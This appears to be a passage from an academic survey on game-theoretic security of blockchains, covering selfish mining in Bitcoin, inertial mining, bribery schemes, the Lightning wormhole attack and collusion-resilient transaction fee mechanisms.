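With these numbers, she needs only a chance of success above one in three. Ford and Böhme conclude that a system of this kind is secure against rational participants only if it is secure against Byzantine ones, in which case the assumption of rationality is unnecessary.

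The argument answers well a common defence of cryptocurrencies, that large holders would never attack a currency in which their own wealth is tied up. They might if they had sold even more of it short. But the general conclusion does not follow from the three premises. The third guarantees that some damaging strategy exists but does not limit its cost. Ford and Böhme note that getting into position costs at most the total value of the system. But that value also limits the attacker's winnings. If an attack costs half of what the system is worth and traders will accept bets on only a tenth of it, she loses money. An attacker who must first buy coins also loses on those when the price falls. Somebody also has to take the other side of her bet. Ford and Böhme expect that she can build up the bet gradually without being noticed, but this becomes harder as $S$ grows.

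This suggests that an analysis should at least state how much a deviator would lose inside the system, so that readers can compare that loss with what she could plausibly gain outside it. The payment schemes described earlier provide such a figure, since a deviator in them loses at least δ.

Ford and Böhme call their argument a rough and informal sketch and mention several cases it does not cover. Members of a closed group who have signed contracts can sue a saboteur, and the police can pursue one who attacks a national currency with verified users. A designer can also avoid the argument by assuming that people need a financial reason to join but will mostly behave honestly afterward, though this works only because it assumes honesty. Ford and Böhme attribute the rarity of such attacks in large systems to frictions such as risk aversion. They note that many deviations, including selfish mining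 in Bitcoin, seem to be profitable even without an outside market.

Their preferred remedy for open systems, building for Byzantine participants, also relies on an assumption about behaviour. They acknowledge that no practical system can withstand misbehaviour by everyone, so designers assume that, for example, fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine. Someone with enough money outside the system may be able to make that assumption false by paying honest participants to misbehave.

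Such bribes can be cheap. Suppose many people vote on whether some event happened, and the system pays 1 to everyone who votes with the majority and nothing to the others. Everyone voting truthfully is an equilibrium. A briber makes a binding promise to pay 1.1 to anyone who votes falsely and ends up in the minority. If most people vote truthfully, a false vote earns 1.1 and a true one earns 1. If most people vote falsely, a false vote earns 1 and a true one earns nothing. As long as no single vote decides the result, voting falsely is better in either case. So everyone votes falsely, nobody is in the minority, and the briber pays nothing.

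Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described this scheme in 2015. The briber must convince voters that she has the money and will pay. A program on a blockchain can guarantee both by holding her deposit. The designer can fine voters who end up in the minority, but the briber can promise to cover the fine too. She then needs a larger deposit, which she still gets back if the scheme works.

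## Bitcoin mining and the search for an honest equilibrium

Ford and Böhme's attacker needs a bet outside the system to profit from breaking it, but a large Bitcoin miner may not need one, because the protocol itself can reward her for deviating. Whether it does depends on which deviations she can make and how honest miners respond.

Bitcoin records payments in blocks, each of which refers to the block before it. To create a block, a miner must solve a puzzle by trial and error, so her chance of creating the next block equals her share of the total computing power. She may attach her block to any earlier one, so the blocks can form a tree instead of a single chain. An honest miner follows the strategy prescribed by Satoshi Nakamoto's protocol. She extends the longest chain she knows of, stays with the one she saw first if two are equally long, and publishes every block immediately. A miner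 receives new coins and fees for a block only if it ends up in the longest chain. Miners call the blocks left out orphans.

The protocol adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that the longest chain grows by about one block every ten minutes, regardless of how much work is wasted. In the long run, a miner's income therefore depends on what fraction of the blocks in that chain are hers. If everyone is honest, this fraction equals her share of the computing power. She can increase the fraction by getting more of her own blocks into the chain, or by getting other miners' blocks thrown out.

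*The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013), an early analysis, overlooks the second possibility. It treats a strategy as a rule that selects which block to extend, given the current tree. A rule is monotonic if, after someone extends the selected block, the rule selects the new block. If everyone else follows the same monotonic rule, a single branch grows forever. A miner who follows it too gets all her blocks into that branch. Another rule would not help her find blocks faster and could only leave some of them outside the branch, so she has no reason to deviate.

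The longest-chain rule is monotonic, but so are infinitely many other rules, such as always following the older branch at a fork. Kroll and colleagues suggest that miners settled on the longest chain because the original software used it, which made it the obvious choice.

Their proof is correct for the game they describe, but miners in that game cannot delay publishing a block. Each miner's payoff also depends on the number of their own blocks rather than their share of the chain, so they gain nothing when someone else's block is lost.

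### Selfish mining

Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, described a profitable deviation they called selfish mining. Suppose Ann has a share α < 1/2 of the computing power and everyone else is honest. When she finds a block, she keeps it secret and mines on top of it, while the others waste effort mining on the block before it. Her next move depends on her lead, the number of blocks she has in reserve. The table shows her strategy and how often she is in each position if α = 0.4 and the others ignore her block in a tie.

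| Position | Share of the time | If Ann finds the next block | If the others find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret blocks | 41.0% | She hides it and leads by 1 | They earn 1 |
| Lead of 1 | 16.4% | She hides it and leads by 2 | She publishes hers, creating a tie |
| Tie, one public block each | 9.8% | She publishes it and earns 2 | They earn 2 and she loses her block |
| Lead of 2 | 10.9% | She hides it and leads by 3 | She publishes both of hers and earns 2 |
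| Lead of 3 or more | 21.9% | Her lead grows by 1 | She publishes one block, which earns 1, and her lead shrinks by 1 |

Ann's only risky position is a lead of 1, because the others can catch up and then win the tie. With a lead of 2 or more, she can always publish a longer chain before they catch up, and the protocol requires them to switch to it. All the blocks they found in the meantime become orphans.

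Over a long period, her lead rises from $k$ to $k+1$ as often as it falls from $k+1$ to $k$, so $\alpha p_k = (1-\alpha)p_{k+1}$, where $p_k$ is the share of the time she spends with a lead of $k$. When $\alpha$ is 40 percent, a lead of $k+1$ is two thirds as common as a lead of $k$.

Of every 100 blocks found, Ann finds 40 and the other miners find 60. Multiplying the frequencies by the payoffs shows that about 34 of hers and 36 of theirs end up in the chain. She loses 6 blocks and they lose 24, so she earns about 48 percent of the rewards with 40 percent of the mining power.

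In general, let γ be the share of the honest power that mines on Ann's block in a tie. If one of these miners finds the next block, Ann and the others earn 1 each. Her share of the chain is then

$$R = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^2\big(4\alpha+\gamma(1-2\alpha)\big)-\alpha^3}{1-\alpha\big(1+(2-\alpha)\alpha\big)},$$

which is greater than α when

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma} < \alpha < \frac12.$$

The threshold is one third if Ann loses every tie, a quarter if the others split evenly, and zero if they all side with her.

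Selfish mining costs Ann money at first. Until the protocol lowers the difficulty, she gets 34 blocks into the chain in the time she could have added 40 by mining honestly. Marmolejo-Cossío, Brigham and colleagues (2019) also note in *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* that the attack is profitable only over a longer period. Adding secret blocks to Kroll and colleagues' model would therefore not have been enough to reveal the problem, because Ann would still show a loss if her payoff counted only her own blocks.

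Eyal and Sirer thought that the real threshold was close to zero, because an attacker can get her block seen first by placing many cheap nodes around the network to detect new blocks and quickly spread hers instead. They proposed that miners choose at random between tied chains, which would make γ one half. They also expected a selfish pool (a group of miners who share their rewards) above the threshold to attract new members until it had a majority and controlled the currency, since each member earns more as the pool grows. They called the danger imminent because some pools already had more than a quarter of the mining power.

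### Larger sets of deviations

Selfish mining is only one deviation, so its threshold does not show that smaller miners should be honest. In November 2013, the blog Freedom to Tinker pointed out that there was no proof that even groups with less than a third of the mining power should be honest.

Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016), in *Blockchain Mining Games*, supplied proofs for two simplified games. In one, miners must publish every block immediately but may extend any block they like. Ann can deviate by ignoring the others' newest block and starting a rival branch from the block before it. To overtake them, she has to find two more blocks than they do from then on. The probability that she ever finds $n$ more is

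$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{n},$$

so with $n = 2$ she succeeds 18 percent of the time if she has 30 percent of the power, and 67 percent of the time if she has 45 percent. In the other game, she may also withhold a block, but everyone learns that she has found one.

In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) instead computed the best deviation against honest miners, to within a small error. After each new block, Ann can accept the public chain, publish enough blocks to overtake it, publish just enough to tie with it, or wait. They argue that more complicated behaviour would gain her nothing. In *Undetectable Selfish Mining*, Bahrani and Weinberg (2023) put the resulting threshold at about 32.9 percent for a miner who loses every tie. The table compares the results for such a miner when everyone else is honest.

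| Deviations allowed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extend any block, publish at once | Honesty is best up to 36.1% (proved) or about 41.8% (computed), but not from 45.5% | Kiayias and colleagues |
| Also withhold blocks, if others know of them | Honesty is best up to at least 30.8% (proved) | Kiayias and colleagues |
| Selfish mining only | Deviating pays above 33.3% | Eyal and Sirer |
| Any secret branch | Deviating pays above about 32.9% | Sapirshtein and colleagues |

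The 30.8 percent figure is lower than 32.9 percent because the proof is not tight. Honest miners ignore an announcement that Ann has found a block, so she faces essentially the same problem in both games.

The optimal deviation improves on selfish mining mainly by having the miner continue longer on a private chain that has fallen behind. A selfish miner gives up as soon as the public chain is longer than hers. According to Sapirshtein and colleagues, a miner with 35 percent of the mining power who has one block against two should keep going and accept the public chain only when it reaches three. The extra profit over selfish mining is small. A miner with a third of the power earns 33.7 percent of the rewards instead of 33.3, and one with 47.5 percent earns 80.2 instead of 78.3. No deviation can earn a miner with a share α of the power more than α/(1−α) of the rewards, because each of her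 blocks can displace at most one of the others'. At 40 percent, this limit is two thirds.

Sapirshtein and colleagues also tested the proposal to break ties at random. It limits miners who would otherwise win most ties, but it lowers the threshold from 25 to 23.2 percent for those who would have won half anyway. Under the existing rule, Ann can create a tie only if she has a block ready when the others publish theirs. Random tie-breaking also lets her create one by catching up later, which gives her a reason to keep mining her own branch when it is behind.

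They also sketch a proof that when blocks take time to travel, a miner of any size can gain from some deviation. Delays occasionally produce a fork by accident, and a miner who has built $k-1$ blocks on one side should not give them all up because the other side has $k$. But the argument works only if $k$ is at least about 1/α. For a miner with 1 percent of the power, this requires an accidental fork about a hundred blocks long in which she found nearly every block on her side, which will essentially never happen.

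All these results assume that only one miner deviates. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues let several miners deviate independently, using a simpler form of selfish mining in which nobody keeps more than two secret blocks. A single miner needs about 38 percent of the power to be sure of profiting from this strategy against honest miners. But if two strategic miners have roughly 20 to 27 percent each and can choose between honesty and this strategy, both being honest is an equilibrium and so is both deviating. A miner's own share of the power is therefore not enough to tell whether honesty is her best choice. With eight strategic miners who have about 11 percent each, all eight earn more if they all deviate than if they are all honest, though this does not show that any of them would start, or that joint deviation is an equilibrium at that size.

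### Detection and evidence

A common objection is that a selfish miner would be noticed. Ann can publish each block under a new address so that nobody can identify her, but her orphans form a pattern that ordinary network delays would not produce. If people realised that someone was mining selfishly, the price of Bitcoin might fall, and her larger share of the coins could be worth less in dollars. She could bet on the fall, as Ford and Böhme suggest, but Bahrani and Weinberg reply that nobody can be sure how the market would react, and this uncertainty may deter a cautious miner.

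They then show that she can avoid the pattern. In their simplified model of an honest network with delays, an orphan appears at each height of the chain with a fixed probability, independently of the other heights. Ordinary selfish mining breaks this independence. Their variant produces orphans more often than the honest network would, but still independently, so the public record looks exactly like that of honest miners on a slower network. The variant is profitable for a miner with 38.2 percent of the mining power, whatever the natural rate of orphans. Someone who could measure the delays separately might still become suspicious, but a designer can't assume that fear of detection will keep large miners honest.

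There is little evidence of selfish mining on Bitcoin itself. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026), in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*, write that observers have seen little of it in more than sixteen years. Lee (2026), in *Bitcoin After Block Rewards*, found no large-scale deviation around 2024, when the block reward halved as scheduled. However, Lee used block audit scores as an indirect measure and did not test for withheld blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues think the absence of attacks may be partly due to the computing power and network connections that an attack requires.

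The signs of selfish mining are stronger on some smaller blockchains. Sheng-Nan Li, Carlo Campajola and Claudio Tessone, cited by Mueller-Frank and colleagues, found patterns consistent with it on several chains, most clearly on Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. Their test looks at how often the same miner finds several blocks in a row. If everyone is honest and there are no delays, knowing who found one block doesn't help predict who will find the next, whereas a selfish miner tends to publish her blocks in runs. Bahrani and Weinberg point out that honest miners can also produce runs. If two miners find blocks at nearly the same time and each continues from her own, the winner of the fork will often have two blocks in a row.

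The clearest case of manipulation involved timestamps rather than withholding. Aviv Yaish, Gilad Stern and Aviv Zohar documented that the mining pool F2Pool had manipulated the timestamps on its blocks on Ethereum, which then also used mining. Timestamps affect how difficult a protocol makes its puzzles, and a miner can exploit this to earn extra rewards. Bahrani and Weinberg know of no earlier clear evidence that a miner had manipulated a protocol's rules for block rewards in practice. In the models above, a miner chooses only which block to extend and when to publish, so their thresholds do not apply to this deviation.

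### Inertial mining

Selfish mining works because honest miners abandon their own blocks for any longer chain, even one that appears suddenly and is only one block longer. Most attempts to stop it change the blockchain, for example by adding timestamps that nobody can forge. Mueller-Frank and colleagues instead leave the blockchain as it is and propose inertial mining, in which honest miners are much more reluctant to switch chains.

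The strategy has a parameter $I$, a whole number of blocks, and consists of the following rules.

- If there is only one chain, extend it.
- If one chain is at least $I$ blocks longer than every other, extend that one.
- Otherwise, stay on the current branch. If it has split beyond the block being extended, choose among the continuations at random, using a shared random signal so that all honest miners choose the same one.
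- Publish every block at once.

When everyone complies, only one chain ever exists, so the honest history is the same as under Nakamoto's protocol. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to a deviation.

Suppose Ann has 40 percent of the computing power and two secret blocks, and the others find one. Under the usual rules, she publishes both blocks and is certain to win. Under inertial mining, if she publishes them at the same moment as the others publish their block, the random signal gives her an even chance of winning. If she publishes later, the others keep mining on their own chain until she leads by $I$ blocks. With $I = 10$ and a lead of one, she would have to extend her lead by nine blocks against a majority of the computing power, and her chance of doing so is $(2/3)^9$, or about 2.6 percent.

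Mueller-Frank and colleagues prove that inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium if every miner has less than half of the computing power and $I$ is large enough. They allow a miner to deviate to any strategy for choosing which blocks to extend and when to publish. In this equilibrium, every miner's share of the chain equals her share of the computing power.

The limit of one half is unavoidable because a miner with more than half of the mining power can ignore everyone else's blocks, extend only her own, and eventually own almost all of the longest chain. She therefore gets everything in any equilibrium. Below one half, the fair outcome is possible but not guaranteed. If one miner is larger than each of the others, it is also an equilibrium for all miners to extend only their own blocks. The largest miner's chain then becomes the longest, and no other miner can gain by deviating because the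 others would never build on their blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider this equilibrium unrealistic, since miners who earn nothing would leave.

### The accounting proof

It is fairly easy to see that inertial mining defeats selfish mining, but harder to rule out every other deviation. Mueller-Frank and colleagues do so by tracking the damage that each of Ann's blocks does.

Suppose miners find $T$ blocks in total, where $T$ is large. The others find about $(1-\alpha)T$ of them. Let $A$ be the number of Ann's blocks in the longest chain, and $D$ the number of the others' blocks that she has displaced from it. Her share of the chain is greater than α if

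$$\frac{A}{A+(1-\alpha)T-D} > \alpha, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (1-\alpha)A+\alpha D > \alpha(1-\alpha)T.$$

Each block that Ann finds gets a score of $1-\alpha$ if it ends up in the chain, plus $\alpha$ for every block it displaces. She finds about $\alpha T$ blocks, so deviating is profitable only if their average score is above $1-\alpha$. A block she mines honestly scores at most $1-\alpha$, because it displaces nothing.

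With 40 percent of the mining power, Ann needs an average above 0.6. Selfish mining against Nakamoto's protocol gives her about 0.75, because 34 of her 40 blocks survive and displace 24 blocks. Against inertial mining, apart from rare events, there are two cases for a block that she withholds or attaches somewhere other than where the others are working.

1. With probability 0.4, Ann also finds the next block. The others may then join her branch without a contest, but her block has displaced no rival at its own height, so it scores at most 0.6.

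2. With probability 0.6, the others find the next block and there is a fork. They follow Ann's side with probability at most one half. If they do, her block survives and displaces one of theirs, which scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

The average is at most 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.54, which is less than 0.6. In general, this bound is $(1-\alpha)(\alpha+\tfrac12)$, which is less than $1-\alpha$ whenever α is below one half.

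The rare events are long lucky streaks in which Ann builds a secret branch so long that the others have to switch to it and lose many blocks at once. Once she is far ahead, her next block is almost certain to survive and displace another, so its score would be too high if each block were judged separately. The proof therefore attributes a displaced block to the block that replaced it only if the replacement is within $J$ blocks of the start of Ann's dishonest run, where $J$ is smaller than $I$. Otherwise, it attributes the loss to the first block of the run, which she mined when such luck was still very unlikely.

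This leaves two small amounts to add to 0.54. The expected damage charged to the first block beyond the initial stretch shrinks exponentially as $J$ grows. The chance that the others have to switch because of a block within that stretch is at most

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{I-J-1},$$

since Ann still has to gain at least that many blocks on them. If $J$ and $I-J$ are large enough, both amounts together fit into the gap between 0.54 and 0.6. The gap closes as α approaches one half, so $I$ has to be larger when the largest miner is close to a majority. Blocks found very recently, whose race is still undecided, need a further allowance, but its effect on the average disappears over time.

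The bound concerns Ann's average result, so a deviation might still do well when she is lucky. Mueller-Frank and colleagues observe that only her long-run share matters. If some strategy gave her more than α on average, she could follow it and start again from the current block whenever her prospects looked poor, until she ended up above α for certain, which the accounts show is impossible.

### Outages, double spending and fees

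Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate how large $I$ must be, but they expect a practical value to suffice unless some miner has very close to half of the mining power. For a miner with 40 percent, their proof requires $I$ to be at least 9, because $(2/3)^{I-J-1}$ must be below 0.06 and $J$ is at least 1. A smaller $I$ may be enough, since the bounds in the proof are loose.

A large $I$ would be inconvenient on a real network, where honest miners sometimes lose contact with one another. Suppose an outage divides them into two groups of equal power, and their branches are equally long when the connection returns. The next block would usually resolve the fork under Nakamoto's protocol, but under inertial mining with $I = 10$, each group would stay on its own branch until one branch led by ten blocks. That takes 100 blocks on average, or about 17 hours, during which the two groups would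 disagree about recent payments. The model has no outages, but Mueller-Frank and colleagues believe the strategy can be made robust to them. They suggest that miners choose between branches at random when a fork is only one block long, since most accidental forks are that short, and they expect the proof to cover this change.

The payoff in these models is also only a share of blocks, but a miner who can replace part of the chain may be able to steal as well. In a double-spending attack, she pays a merchant in a public block while a secret branch contains a conflicting payment to herself. If the merchant hands over the goods and her branch then becomes the longest, she keeps both the goods and the money. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that a miner who already profits from selfish mining can attempt this continually at no extra cost, and will eventually succeed. For a miner just below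 the threshold, the thefts might make selfish mining worthwhile. Similarly, by the theorem on inertial mining, Ann cannot increase her share of the chain, but a large enough theft could still compensate her for the blocks she expects to lose.

Another simplification is that every block is worth the same. Bitcoin's fixed reward is due to shrink to nothing, leaving miners with fees and whatever else they can earn from the contents of a block. In Lee's model, a miner deviates if the extra gain is at least

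$$\frac{p_{\text{honest}}-p_{\text{deviate}}}{p_{\text{deviate}}}\,X,$$

where each $p$ is her chance of getting a block into the chain and $X$ is what an honest miner would earn from it. If delaying a block lowers its chance of surviving from 99 to 98 percent, a private gain of about 1 percent of $X$ is enough. As the fixed reward disappears, $X$ falls unless fees replace it, and smaller gains become tempting.

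Finally, the theorem considers one deviating miner at a time and assumes everyone else follows the inertial strategy. A pool whose members act together counts as a single miner. If two miners who each had 30 percent of the mining power merged, they would have a majority, and the fair equilibrium would no longer exist.

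## Joint deviations by self-interested coalitions

A Nash equilibrium need not withstand joint deviations, such as two miners merging or Ann paying Ben to bid zero in the second-price auction. Game theorists have extended Nash equilibrium to groups in several ways, which differ mainly in what counts as a gain for the group.

### Counting a coalition's gain

Let $s$ be the honest strategy profile and $C$ a coalition whose members switch together to some other plan $s'_C$ while everyone else remains honest. Three common conditions are

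$$
\begin{aligned}
k\text{-resilience:}\quad & u_i(s) \ge u_i(s'_C, s_{-C}) \ \text{ for every } i \in C,\\
\text{strong Nash equilibrium:}\quad & u_i(s) \ge u_i(s'_C, s_{-C}) \ \text{ for at least one } i \in C,\\
\text{collusion resilience:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{i \in C} u_i(s) \ge \sum_{i \in C} u_i(s'_C, s_{-C}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Under k-resilience, no member of a coalition of up to $k$ agents gains from a joint deviation. In a strong Nash equilibrium, the coalition can be any size, including all the players, and some of its members may gain but not all of them. Under collusion resilience, which Rain and colleagues introduced for payment channels, the members' total payoff does not rise for any coalition except the full set of players. Each condition must hold for every permitted coalition $C$ and every joint plan $s'_C$.

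If no member of a coalition gains from a joint deviation, their total payoff cannot rise, and if the total does not rise, the members cannot all have gained. With $n$ players, $(n-1)$-resilience therefore implies collusion resilience. But collusion resilience does not imply strong Nash equilibrium, because only strong Nash equilibrium covers a deviation by all players together.

Rain and colleagues illustrate the differences with two small games. In both, Ann and Ben can each comply or deviate, and Cal has no choice to make. Everyone gets 1 unless Ann and Ben both deviate.

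| Payoffs if both deviate | 2-resilient? | Collusion resilient? | Strong Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 5, Ben −2, Cal 0 | No | No | Yes |
| Ann 3, Ben −2, Cal 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the game where Ann gets 5, Ben would refuse to take part unless she compensated him. The pair's total rises from 2 to 3, so she can pay him 3.5 and leave each of them with 1.5. The definition of strong Nash equilibrium doesn't rule out this deviation because it leaves out payments between members. In the other game, the pair's total falls from 2 to 1, so no payment between them could leave both better off. Complying is still not 2-resilient, because Ann would gain if Ben went along for some reason.

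Rain and colleagues prefer to compare colluders' total payoffs because colluders can share their profits, or may all be accounts of one person. The stricter condition is still useful if Ben might help Ann for reasons the payoffs don't include.

### Why such equilibria are scarce

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and a second suspect each choose whether to stay silent or confess. Higher payoffs are better here, and Ann's is listed first.

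| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess. But both would then gain by switching to silence together. This joint deviation rules out the only profile that survives single deviations, so no profile is 2-resilient or a strong Nash equilibrium.

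Mutual confession does count as collusion resilient, because that condition ignores the coalition of all players. With more players, a game may have no collusion resilient profile even with this exemption. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are dividing 3 dollars. Each names a division, and any division that at least two of them name takes effect. If no two agree, nobody gets anything. In every outcome, some pair has less than 3 dollars between them, and those two can both get more by naming a different division together, so no profile withstands deviations by every pair.

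One response, proposed by Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston in 1987, is to ignore joint deviations that some of the deviators would themselves abandon. Mutual confession in the prisoner's dilemma then counts as stable, since each suspect would break a pact of silence. This is reasonable if colluders cannot hold one another to an agreement, but on a blockchain they often can, by having a program hold their deposits.

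### The wormhole attack

The Lightning Network lets people who don't share a payment channel pay each other through intermediaries. Suppose Ann wants to send Ben 100 coins along a path through Cal, Dora and Eve, who each charge a fee of 1 coin.

1. Ben picks a secret number and sends Ann a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint that anyone can check against the number but nobody can turn back into it.

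2. Ann locks 103 coins in her channel with Cal, who can claim them only by presenting the secret before a deadline. Cal locks 102 for Dora on the same condition, Dora locks 101 for Eve, and Eve locks 100 for Ben.

3. Ben presents the secret to Eve and collects 100. Eve now knows it and collects 101 from Dora, who collects 102 from Cal, who collects 103 from Ann.

Each intermediary receives 1 more than they pay out. In 2019, Giulio Malavolta and co-authors described how two intermediaries can cheat the one between them. Instead of claiming her 101 from Dora, Eve privately sends the secret to Cal, who uses it to collect 103 from Ann. Dora never sees the secret, so she cannot claim anything from Cal, and the payments on either side of her expire.

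| | Honest routing | Wormhole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cal | 1 | 103 |
| Dora | 1 | 0 |
| Eve | 1 | −100 |
| Cal and Eve together | 2 | 3 |

For a general fee $f$, the colluders collect $3f$ instead of $2f$, minus the small cost of having Cal's money locked until the deadline. Ann pays what she expected and Ben receives his 100, so neither has reason to complain, but Dora has tied up 101 coins and earns no fee.

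An analysis of one deviator at a time misses this attack because neither colluder can carry it out alone. If Eve failed to claim from Dora, she would lose 100 coins. Cal cannot claim from Ann without the secret, and if the others are honest he learns it only when Dora claims from him. The deviation does not violate strong Nash equilibrium either, since Eve's own payoff falls from 1 to −100 before Cal repays her. Adding the colluders' payoffs together reveals the attack, which Rain and colleagues use to prove that honest routing is not collusion resilient.

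The game also has to include the relevant moves. Rain and colleagues note that an earlier model of Lightning left out routing fees, so it could not represent the theft of those fees. The usual cryptographic proofs did not reveal the attack either, because they show that a protocol behaves like an idealised version of itself, and a faithful idealisation of Lightning also permits the attack.

A protocol called Fulgor prevents it by giving each link of the path a different secret. Ann sends each intermediary a number, which the intermediary must subtract from the secret she receives to claim her own payment. Cal and Eve do not know Dora's number, so they cannot work out the secret that opens Ann's payment without her.

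### Collusion with the auctioneer

In most economic research on collusion in auctions, bidders cooperate against the seller. In a transaction fee auction, the miner acts as the auctioneer and may be one of the colluders. Their payments to each other then cancel out. If the miner colludes with all the users, their joint payoff is

$$W = \text{value of the confirmed transactions} - \text{money burned}.$$

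They can raise $W$ by getting more valuable transactions confirmed or by reducing the burn. In *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) compare three definitions of resistance to such collusion. In each, the miner's honest strategy is to follow the mechanism's inclusion rule and add no bids of her own. The definitions differ in who colludes and which bidding strategy serves as the reference.

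| Condition | Colluders | Reference for the users |
|---|---|---|
| c-side-contract-proofness | The miner and up to $c$ users | The bidding strategy the mechanism recommends |
| Global side-contract-proofness | The miner and all users | The bidding strategy the mechanism recommends |
| Off-chain-agreement-proofness | The miner and all users | Some bidding strategy $\sigma$, not necessarily the recommended one |

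Hao Chung and Elaine Shi introduced c-side-contract-proofness, which requires that the coalition cannot do better than by being honest, whatever the other users bid. Tim Roughgarden introduced off-chain-agreement-proofness. He also wanted to analyse auctions in which users do not bid their values, such as those where winners pay their own bids, and his definition requires only that some strategy $\sigma$ maximises $W$ when every user follows it. Under $\sigma$, each user must submit a single bid that depends only on her own value, so she cannot stay out on the grounds that someone else values the place more.

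A mechanism can resist the coalition of everybody without resisting smaller coalitions. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, describe an auction for one place in which the highest bidder pays the miner the third-highest bid. Three users value the place at 1, ½ and ¼. If all bid truthfully, the miner receives ¼ and the middle user gets nothing. If the middle user bids 2, she wins and still pays ¼, so she and the miner have a joint payoff of ½ instead of ¼. The auction still resists the full coalition, because giving the place to a user who values it less lowers everybody's joint payoff, in this case from 1 to ½.

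Chung and colleagues describe an auction in which a group of users can profit from a fake bid, but one user colluding with the miner cannot. The auction burns all payments and has room for everyone. The price is 2 if there are at most ten bids, and 1 if there are more. Suppose ten users each value a place at 2, so they gain nothing by paying 2. If they add one fake bid, they pay 11 in total for places worth 20, a joint gain of 9. One user colluding with the miner gains nothing this way, because a fake bid costs at least 1 and lowers her own price by at most 1.

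If a mechanism is $c$-side-contract-proof for every $c$, it is globally side-contract-proof. If it also recommends a single bid per user, it is off-chain-agreement-proof, since the recommended strategy can serve as $\sigma$.

### A mechanism with two reference strategies

Under off-chain-agreement-proofness, the bidding strategy that satisfies the condition on users can differ from the one that satisfies the condition on collusion. Chung and colleagues use this flexibility in a mechanism for a block with $k$ places.

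- The mechanism recommends that a user with value $v$ bid $1/(v+2)$, which is always below 1.
- If any bids are below 1, the miner considers only those. She includes them all if they fit, and otherwise chooses $k$ of them at random.
- If no bid is below 1, she includes the $k$ highest bids.
- The blockchain confirms every included transaction. Nobody pays anything and the miner earns nothing.

The recommended bid is a dominant strategy. Any bid below 1 puts a user in the group that the miner considers first, and the exact amount below 1 makes no difference. If nobody else bids below 1, she is certain to get a place. If someone else does, bidding 1 or more would exclude her.

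The mechanism is also incentive compatible for the miner, because she earns zero whatever she does.

For off-chain-agreement-proofness, let $\sigma(v) = v+1$. If all users follow this strategy, no bid is below 1 and the places go to the $k$ users with the highest values. The protocol burns nothing, so $W$ is maximal. A user cannot lose by bidding above her value because nobody pays.

The mechanism is not globally side-contract-proof. Suppose there is one place, which Ann values at 9 and Ben at 1. Under the recommended strategy they bid 1/11 and 1/3, and the miner picks between them at random, so $W$ is 5 on average. If they bid 10 and 2 instead, Ann gets the place and $W$ is 9.

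Using the revelation principle to make this mechanism truthful would stop it from being off-chain-agreement-proof. In the truthful version, users would report their values, and the mechanism would treat a report of $b$ as a bid of $1/(b+2)$. Honest users and the miner would get the same outcomes as before. But every report would become a bid below 1, so colluders could no longer bid $v+1$ to signal that they want the places to go to the highest bidders. When users outnumber places, the inclusion rule would choose among them at random whatever they reported, and the colluders could do better if the miner ignored the rule and picked the users with the highest values.

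Chung and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds for both kinds of side-contract-proofness, both of which require a single bidding strategy to satisfy all the conditions. The blockchain must repeat the conversion itself when it computes payments, because a dishonest miner might otherwise apply it incorrectly.

They call their mechanism contrived, and nobody would use it, but it satisfies every condition in Roughgarden's original list even when users outnumber places. They think this suggests that global side-contract-proofness is the better definition for mechanisms where honest play is meant to be an equilibrium.

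### The impossibility theorem

Chung and colleagues prove that when block space is limited, no mechanism that ever confirms a transaction can be incentive compatible for users, incentive compatible for the miner, and globally side-contract-proof. Their revelation principle lets them consider only truthful mechanisms. The proof is fairly short for deterministic mechanisms.

1. The confirmed transactions must be the most valuable ones. If the mechanism confirmed Ben's transaction and left out a more valuable one of Ann's, the two could swap bids and raise $W$.

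2. The burn can depend only on how many transactions the block confirms. If two blocks confirmed the same number and one burned less, the colluders could always imitate the cheaper one, using fake bids where necessary.

3. Let $m$ be the largest number of transactions the mechanism ever confirms. Whenever at least $m$ users have high enough values, it must confirm $m$ of them, or the colluders would build a block that did.

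4. Suppose $m+1$ users have high values, and the lowest, $v_{m+1}$, is below all the others. The top $m$ users win, and each must pay exactly $v_{m+1}$. If a winner paid more, she would do better to bid just above $v_{m+1}$. If she paid less, a user with a value slightly below $v_{m+1}$ in her position would overbid to get her place.

5. The miner can therefore add a fake bid just above $v_{m+1}$. It is not confirmed, so it costs her nothing. The burn stays the same and every winner pays more, so the miner gains by deviating.

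With one place and no burn, the last two steps describe Vickrey's auction and the seller's fake bid.

Randomised mechanisms need a different argument, because a bid may win only with some probability. Suppose there are $k$ places, $k$ users with value $b$ and one more with value $b-\delta$. The user with value $b-\delta$ can never win, since the colluders would give her place to someone who values it more. A user with value $b$ could not win either if she bid below $b-\delta$. When she wins with a bid of $b$, she must therefore pay at least $b-\delta$, or users with slightly lower values would gain by imitating her. Her gain is then at most $\delta$.

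The losing bid cannot affect the users' total gain, because the miner or the colluders could replace it with any other losing bid for free. So $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, and the users' gain must be zero. Chung and colleagues repeat this argument with fewer users tied at the top until one user remains, who also gains nothing by bidding truthfully. But if her value is high enough, she could gain by bidding less, because she would still win with some probability and pay no more than her lower bid, so truthful bidding is not optimal.

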